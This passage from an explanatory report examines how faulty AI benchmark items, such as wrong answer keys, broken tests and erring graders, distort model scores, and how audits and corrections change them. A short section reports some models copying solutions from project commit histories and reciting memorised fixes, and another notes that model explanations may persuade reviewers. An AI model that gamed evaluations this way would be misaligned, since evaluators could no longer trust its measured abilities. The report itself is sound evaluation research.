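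More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. The sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, so Gema and colleagues adjusted for this and estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The faults included wrong keys, questions with several right answers or none, and questions that referred to an equation that wasn't shown. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, including one whose answer key said that the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

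The faulty virology questions hid large differences between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the whole subject and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% on the questions without faults and tied for first. These figures imply that it matched the answer key on about 30% of the faulty questions, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The estimate that 6.49% of the questions are faulty limits how many of a model's failures could be the test's fault. If a model scored 90% and missed every faulty question, those questions would account for about 65% of its failures. If it matched the answer key on 30% of them, as Llama did in virology, they would account for about 45%.

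### Items that every model misses

An item that every model gets wrong seems especially likely to be faulty. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, tested this on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks of questions about images. They ran 12 models from five companies eight times on each item. No model ever gave the expected answer on 695 items, and a manual check found that about 193 of those (27.8%) were defective. Some had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. In others, the scoring program might reject a correct answer because of rounding or because the model wrote it in an equivalent form.

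The other 500 or so items appear to be sound questions that every model failed. In Guo's study of ImageNet, by contrast, 61% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers missed were mislabeled. The chance that a unanimous failure is the test's fault therefore depends on how many faulty items the test contains and how often models fail its sound ones.

To look for faults more widely, Yuan and colleagues then removed items that models could answer without the image and items that nearly all the models solved, which left 8,831. Automatic rules flagged 5,477 of these as suspicious, for example because the models' most common answer differed from the answer key. Five AI models judged each suspicious item, saw one another's verdicts and judged again. People then reviewed every item that at least three of the five had judged faulty, and confirmed 1,569 faults.

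That is 18% of the items that had survived the earlier filters. Only about 193 defective items had been marked wrong for every model, so at least one model must have matched the answer key on most of the 1,569. A search limited to items that every model failed would have missed those. Yuan and colleagues caution that the AI judges may share blind spots and that other reviewers might have decided some cases differently.

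Even after this cleaning, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged only 66.8% across seven groups of abilities. Yuan and colleagues attributed 41.5% of its errors to faulty reasoning about pictures it had seen correctly and 22.8% to misperceiving them.

### When experts dispute the answer

For research-level questions, even experts may not agree on which answers are wrong. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its literature-searching agent, Crow, and independent experts. They found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology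 answers are wrong* puts the rate of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29%.

FutureHouse blamed the way the exam's makers selected questions. The makers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong and told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking each explanation. FutureHouse argued that this favoured trick questions and trivia, such as which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year.

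The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They confirm that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. They had also run two audits, in which students from leading American universities worked through 200 questions each time. The organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the second audit, the makers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public questions, with a margin of about five percentage points either way because of the sample size.

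A separate review put the rate of disputed questions at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The exam's makers argue that a single reviewer can miss something important and mention cases where the answer depended on a decades-old paper that only one reviewer knew.

They also defend questions whose answers rest on contributors' own experiments and that published research may not confirm. These answers may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them, and a model that reasons correctly from the published evidence may be marked wrong.

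*HLE-Verified* (2026) applies a more demanding standard to the same exam. Its reviewers approved 668 of the 2,500 questions as written and revised another 1,143. They also looked for explanations that did not match the question or answer, so a question they did not approve as written may still have had a correct answer.

Selecting the exam's questions for difficulty also raised the share of faulty ones, so fault rates of 15% to 30% are weak evidence of how often experts write faulty questions in general.

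### Tests that reject working code

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a review of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks that its o3 model, released in 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. All of these tasks had passed a check in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and OpenAI kept 500.

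In 49 tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, so that the diagrams would show the type of each variable. The tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. A model could solve the problem and still fail every test because it used another name.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of them, the original programmer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library at once. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

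OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code. Tests that accept bad code would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, which suggests that such weak tests are common. The 16.4% figure is therefore a minimum for faults of all kinds.

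### Answers remembered from training

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI attributed this to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Developers often train models on code from the public projects that SWE-bench draws its tasks from.

One of the 31 tasks required a new setting called "edit_only", but its description did not clearly state this. GPT-5.2 added the setting after recalling, in its written reasoning, that version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software might have introduced it. The model used information that the task did not provide, though it may have learned this from the software's release notes rather than from the benchmark.

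To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to get a model to reveal details. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short extract of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID number alone.

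OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from memory, because OpenAI published no count of contaminated tasks, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed may also be able to work it out.

Memorisation is easiest to spot when the answer key is wrong, because a model has little other reason to give the expected answer. Gema and colleagues found that in two MMLU subjects, law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, and suggest that the models had memorised them. In law, a model could also have matched the key without having seen the questions, because some of them assumed American law without saying so and the model may have made the same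 assumption.

Exposure to test items can also lower a score. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures were also in its training set, each with a different label there. When they removed the duplicates from the training set and retrained a small model, its accuracy on those pictures rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. The original model had apparently memorized the training labels, which the test counted as wrong.

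### Scoring 80% on a test that is 30% broken

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

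In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five trained engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

In one broken task, the instructions specified the exact spacing of entries in a table of contents, and the examples began with one space. The hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

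Yet the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nobody could pass a broken task, the maximum score on a test with 30% broken tasks would be 70%. The model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' count.

Weak tests explain only part of the model's score. These tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this fault more often than any other, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. If the model had passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, it would have scored about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. Its actual score was higher, so it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults,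 such as overly strict tests or missing instructions.

A model can pass a strict test by luck. If the tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, a model that follows the project's naming habits may guess the right one. The task is broken because the result depends on that guess, but if the model guesses right in four runs out of ten, the task still adds 0.4 of a task to its average score.

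A model may also have memorized the original fix, or may find it. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes to the code). Some of the tasks that reviewers judged broken may have been fair, which would also make a high score less surprising.

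The share of failures caused by faults in the test can vary widely, even when the score and the share of broken tasks are known. The table uses the earlier formula for faulty answer keys, with 30% of tasks broken and a score of 80.3%.

| Pass rate on sound tasks | Pass rate on broken tasks | Share of failures on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 100% |
| 95% | 46% | 82% |
| 90% | 58% | 64% |
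| 85% | 69% | 47% |
| 80% | 81% | 29% |

A model in the top row and a model in the bottom row both score 80.3%. The first passes every sound task, so all its failures come from flaws in the benchmark. The second still fails one sound task in five. Telling them apart requires scoring sound and broken tasks separately.

### Why counts of broken tasks differ

Other researchers have since reviewed the same 731 tasks and reached very different totals. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and revised 102 of them, mostly because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports repairing 391 tasks and removing 89, together 66% of the benchmark. A task can need repair without being unusable, so the 66% does not contradict OpenAI's 30%.

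Reviewers who agree that a task is broken may also disagree about why. OpenAI's agents and engineers chose overlapping fault categories in 74% of cases. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a study that compared AI auditors' findings with faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Crediting an auditor for every faulty task it flagged, whatever its reason, overstated the share of known faults it found by up to 54 percentage points.

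OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models, instead of adapting old project records. That should remove some faults, but instructions can still be ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose makers wrote and reviewed their own instructions, were underspecified. It counted a task as underspecified if most of the passing models had skipped a requirement that the instructions did not state. Since those models passed anyway, the missing requirements did not necessarily lower any model's score.

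### Faults among failures and faults in the whole test

The next table separates the fault rate among the items that reviewers examined from the known or estimated rate in the whole test.

| Review | Items examined | Faulty among those | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues, ImageNet | 676 apparent mistakes by one model | 44% | at least 1.5% |
| Gema and colleagues, MMLU | 5,700 random questions | over 9% | 6.5% (estimate) |
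| Yuan and colleagues, 18 image benchmarks | 695 items that all 12 models missed | 27.8% | at least 0.8%, or 6.7% after the wider search |
| FutureHouse, Humanity's Last Exam | 321 chemistry and biology questions | about 30% | at least 4% |
| The exam's makers, Humanity's Last Exam | sample of 200 questions | 15.4% | 15.4% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
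| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |

When reviewers examined only failures or suspicious items, the rate of faulty items among those is always higher than in the whole test, because faults are concentrated among failures. The gap depends on how many items the reviewers left out. On ImageNet, the panel ignored the pictures the model got right, about 97% of them, so the two rates differ by a factor of 30. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined more than a quarter of the benchmark, so the rates differ by a factor of less than four.

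The fault rate among one model's failures may not apply to another's. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% describes tasks that o3 often failed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failed tasks. If the model with that score failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would account for 86% of its failures. But if it solved 31 of them, the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, the other 51 would account for only 53%. The remaining 44 or so failures would be on tasks that OpenAI had not reviewed or had found no fault in.

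## What models score once a benchmark has been corrected

Counting faulty items shows only roughly how many of a model's failures they caused. Repairing the test and running the models again is a more direct check. Scores should come close to 100% if faulty items caused most of the failures, but models should keep failing the remaining cases if those really are harder.

### FrontierMath, where 42% of the problems had errors

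FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The first version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them and bases its scores on the rest.

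Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one problem was faulty, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved it. The other was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. One of the published sample problems was also misstated, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

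A full audit followed after OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians then reviewed them one by one. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The final count was higher, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes in the second version, released on June 12.

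| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the first version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the second version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed similar.

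The difference between those two models' scores overstates the effect of the correction, because Fable 5 is also newer. The share of faulty problems gives a better idea of what the old scores meant. If no model could earn points on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 was 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% means that it solved about 87% of the sound problems. If it matched the key on a fifth of the faulty ones, it solved about 72% of the sound ones. Either way, most of the gap between 50% and 100% came from the test. (Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an estimate from October 2025, also rests on the uncorrected problems.)

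OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which could give its models an advantage. The scores on the first version show no clear sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the second version came out, the leading model was Fable 5 from Anthropic, which has no such access.

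By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 correct answers on the tier's just 41 private problems. For Fable 5, 量子位 gives 90.2% and Epoch AI gives 88%, a difference of one problem. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Models have now matched every answer key, which is good evidence that few wrong keys remain, because a wrong key is hard to match by chance when the answer is a long number.

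### When the grader makes the mistakes

A grader can reject a correct response even when the question is sound and the stored answer is correct. This is common when answers are formulas, because people can write the same formula in many ways. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The stored answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the grader compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model no credit.

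Ansari and colleagues corrected six physics benchmarks for both kinds of fault. The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over four attempts per question (five for the original CritPt scores).

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
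| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The first three benchmarks draw on published exercises and exams. Experts wrote HLE-Physics, which is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the last two benchmarks, one on condensed-matter theory and one on research-level physics.

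Grader errors account for 40 of the 56 failures that the experts reviewed on PHYBench, and for 48 of 74 on PRISM-Physics. They probably matter on CritPt too. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score on all 70 CritPt challenges is 32.3%, but it scored 82.6% on 56 of them before the experts repaired any questions. If it had failed all 14 omitted challenges, it would still have scored 66% overall. So most of the rise came from the change in evaluation, and repairing the questions added only about five points. However, CritPt's official answers are secret, so the experts had to derive their own, and the 82.6% is reliable only if those answers are correct.

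Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge that grades answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems on which the best models scored about 85%. First, a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647, and set aside 247 that a judge cannot mark by comparing final answers, such as requests for a proof and questions about a missing picture. The cleaned collection is called Omni-MATH-2.

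Two judges, Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then marked the same answers to the other 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge is a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained for the purpose. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faults in the problem or its stored answer. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

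If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or 7% of the test, when the best models were missing only about 15%. Yet Omni-Judge and the other judge, GPT-5 mini, gave GPT-5 almost the same total, so Omni-Judge must have accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected right ones. Its mistakes did not cancel out for every model. On the hardest quarter of the problems, it scored three of the five models 7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and the other two 2 to 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

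A better judge can't make up for a faulty problem. For 28 of the problems with missing pictures, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Ballon and colleagues also did not systematically check the stored answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The stored answer lists four pairs but leaves out others, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to trust the stored one, marked it wrong. The 14 faults among 100 disagreements show that even the cleaned set has a noise ceiling below 100%.

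### What the models still get wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave an accepted answer in fewer than two of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining physics questions, or about 10%. One of these questions required the model to work out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, and add them. In all four attempts, it found the numbers but added their reciprocals instead. On another question, about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength in all four attempts that it had been told to leave out.

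Other failures came from applying a correct rule where it doesn't hold. In a problem about an exploding projectile, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed, and it did so in every attempt. The rule describes all the fragments at one moment, but they can land at different times. The model also missed special cases. It accepted a claim that a certain material is a superconductor, although the question allowed a case in which electrons cannot move between atoms.

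These questions cover specialised topics, but the model made a similar mistake on several of them by not checking its answer against the conditions in the question. A model that was better at checking in general might therefore avoid several of these mistakes at once.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples of older tests to make what they called "platinum benchmarks", and models also got some of these much easier questions wrong. But the models they tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so those failures are weak evidence of how often current models get easy questions wrong.

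Correction can also reveal differences between models. GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points on the original CritPt and by 33 on the corrected version. Some of the 33-point lead may come from software tools, which GPT-5.6-Sol could use in the corrected test and Gemini could not. Smaller models still score low. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, rose from 5.4% to only 28.2% on CritPt.

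### How a correction can inflate scores

Deleting questions that a model failed raises its score even if the questions were sound. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 sound questions correctly, and reviewers mistakenly delete five of the ten it missed. Its score becomes 90 out of 95, or 94.7%, and its error rate almost halves. If the reviewers had deleted five of the 100 questions at random, its expected score would have stayed at 90%.

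HLE-Physics shows how much a corrected score can depend on the reviewers' judgement. They reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt and excluded 86 of them, leaving 116 of the benchmark's 202 questions. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions, so the exclusions alone could explain the whole rise.

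This result is fair if all 86 questions were faulty. If a quarter of them were sound and the model would have failed those, its corrected score would be about 66%. The score could also be too low, because excluding a question gives the model no credit for solving it. Ansari and colleagues note that in many cases the model had produced a correct solution when the stored solution was wrong.

Reviewing one model's failures can also favour that model over its rivals. Faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol missed are removed from HLE-Physics, but any that only Fable 5 missed stay in and still count against Fable 5. After the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. Fable 5's total fell by the equivalent of about seven correct answers, and GPT-5.6-Sol's by about four. The choice of questions to review may account for the wider lead.

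Reviewers may also wrongly side with a model after reading its argument. Suppose a model fails 100 questions on a test of 1,000, and the answer key is wrong in 60 of those cases. A correct review would raise its score from 90% to 96%. If the model's explanations also persuade reviewers in 10 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, the score becomes 97%, and the extra point hides a quarter of the model's real errors.

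Several of these audits run that risk. The physicists saw the model's responses along with the questions. The mathematicians who checked Omni-Judge's decisions on GPT-5's answers consulted a group of AI models, including GPT-5, on at least some hard cases. In the FrontierMath audit, models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the screening, and those two companies' models now lead the ranking.

### Designs that limit the bias

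Reviewers can avoid the first two problems by examining every question, whatever the models answered, and by repairing faulty questions instead of deleting them. The experts did this for CMT-Benchmark. They repaired 29 of its 50 questions, excluded one, and used the same grader before and after the corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 points, and excluding one question could account for little more than one of them. Fable 5 gained 32 points and Gemini 28, and the order of the three stayed the same. Of the six physics corrections, this one gives the strongest evidence that faulty questions had been lowering scores.

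A repair can make a question easier, for example by stating an assumption that a good physicist would have supplied. One CritPt problem required an energy but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Adding the convention was fair because nobody could have worked out which was intended. Whether other repairs were fair is more a matter of judgement. The repairs raised scores on CritPt as a whole by only about five points, so any unfair help added at most about that much.

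FrontierMath also did well in this respect, since Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The removals matter most on Tier 4, which lost seven of its 48 private problems. Fable 5 answered 36 of the remaining 41 correctly, or 88%. Even if all seven removed problems had been sound and Fable 5 had failed every one, it would have scored 75%, about twice GPT-5.4 Pro's result on the old version. It matters more whether the 135 corrections were right.

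Researchers can hide the models' answers from reviewers to keep the reviewers from siding with the models. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 questions in random order. The four leading models disagreed on 445, and all twelve models had missed another 107. The last 60 were controls, drawn at random from the questions every model had answered correctly, to show how often the reviewer objects to questions that cause no trouble. The reviewer didn't know which group a question came from or what any model had answered, and it had to choose its own answer before rating the answer key.

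This correction had a much smaller effect than the one in physics. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, apart from two models that had been tied. One of those two, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 86.8% to 89.9%, so its error rate fell by only about a quarter. The reviewer considered the answer key wrong for only four of the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models disagreed. Most of the others were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer.

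Hiding the answers does not help when the reviewer and the models share a mistaken belief. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The reviewer flagged 59 of these, and in 45 cases it had chosen the models' answer itself. The key may be wrong, or language models may learn the same mistake from similar training data. Only someone with independent knowledge of medicine can tell, and the researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

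## Whether the last stretch has taken longer, and how forecasts of it fared

If the last points on a benchmark are slow to gain, the dates of record scores should show that each point near the top took longer than the points before it. If the work also gets slower, each halving of the error rate should take longer too.

### When the best models passed each mark

| Benchmark | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
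|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | May 2024 | March 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | late 2024 | November 2025 | – | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | by March 2026 | by June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 |

The GPQA Diamond dates are the release months of models on the list kept by Vals AI, which ran all the tests. In Epoch AI's own runs, the 50% mark came a month later, in June 2024. The later SWE-bench Verified scores come from developers' reports collected by the directory There's An AI For That, where the highest score is 87.6%.

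The first FrontierMath date is an estimate. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 38% on the uncorrected Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 40% of the problems in that version were faulty, and Epoch AI rescales old scores to allow for this. Dividing 38% by the 60% of problems that were sound gives 63%.

The dates for older benchmarks are less precise. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% in 2021. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset, so models passed all four marks within about four years. On ImageNet, the best score had reached 91% by 2021 but was still far from 95% a year later. On MMLU, the 95% mark means little because about 6.5% of the questions are faulty.

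The next table shows how fast scores rose between records.

| Stretch | Time | Days per point | Months per error halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 50.3% to 80.8% | 10 months | 10 | 7.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, 80.8% to 91.7% | 8 months | 22 | 6.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, 91.7% to 95.5% | 3 months | 24 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 33.2% to 74.9% | 12 months | 9 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 74.9% to 80.9% | 3.6 months | 18 | 9.1 |
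| SWE-bench Verified, 80.9% to 87.6% | 4.7 months | 21 | 7.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 63% to 88% | 3 months | 4 | 2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 88% to 98% | 3 months | 9 | 1.3 |

On all three benchmarks, a point in the last stretch took more than twice as long to gain as a point in the first. But halving the error rate did not take longer, and on GPQA Diamond it took less than half as long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 16 or 17 of the 198 questions wrong in November 2025, and three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro got nine wrong.

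The FrontierMath figures rest on very few problems. Claude Fable 5 missed five of the 41 private Tier 4 problems and GPT-6 Astra missed one. If GPT-6 Astra had missed two, the last stretch would have taken 2.3 months per halving, slightly longer than the one before. Still, scores rose fast. The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026.

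### Waiting for the next record

Each stretch in the table ends when a new record arrives, so the table leaves out any wait after the latest record. The omission matters for GPQA Diamond, where no model on Vals AI's list had beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by September 1, 2026. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 96.0% for the new model. The error rate fell from 8.3% in November 2025 to 4.0% in September 2026, a rate of more than nine months per halving, compared with 6.6 months in the previous stretch. Progress above 92% therefore slowed on both measures.

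Evaluators report different scores for the same model, however, which makes the comparison less reliable. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, while Vals AI gives it 95.2%. That 0.6-point difference is as large as the record's whole rise between February and September. Google scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, according to There's An AI For That, so by Google's figure the model had not passed 95%.

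Progress on SWE-bench Verified can look slower than it is when the period measured includes a wait for the next record. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a gain of six points in six months. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already completed that gain on November 24, 2025, when it reached 80.9%, so the six points took less than four months. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Measured from one record to the next, the error rate has halved every eight or nine months throughout.

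Some of that last gain may not reflect better programming. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 87.6% means it passed 438 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in all but 418. The model must therefore have passed at least 20 faulty tasks, for the same possible reasons as the leader on SWE-Bench Pro. Changes to the test software can also raise scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed.

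### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden tried to predict the whole rise in benchmark scores. He started with the scores of eight models of different sizes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than the small models needed for efficient training. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a curve of scores against size would have underestimated how much scores could improve with larger models.

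Finnveden therefore plotted accuracy against the models' loss in predicting the next token. He then used published power laws to estimate the model size, data and compute needed to reach each level of loss. This method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores:

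rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

For example, on a test with four options per question and a human score of 90%, chance is 25%. Finnveden assumed a maximum about five points above the human score, which here is 95%. A model with 60% accuracy would then get a rescaled score of 50%. The assumed maximum matters most for scores near the top, where setting it a few points too high can make a nearly finished benchmark look as if it has room left.

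Scores in most categories rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of loss. Finnveden expected an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) in the long run, with scores near chance at first, then a faster rise, then a slow approach to a limit. But when scores are noisy, one cannot tell where such a curve will bend until there are many points beyond the bend. He made two extrapolations, one with straight lines and one with sigmoids that ran from 0% to 100% and were steepest at 50%.

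He thought the straight lines might work well up to 90% but would be too optimistic about milestones above it. The sigmoids were his median guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores still seemed to follow a straight line and might continue to do so until 80% or 90%.

On these fits, reaching near-maximum performance would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought that simply scaling up the same kind of model would more likely than not reach that level after an increase of 100,000 to a million times. He expected such a model to still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

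### The two follow-ups

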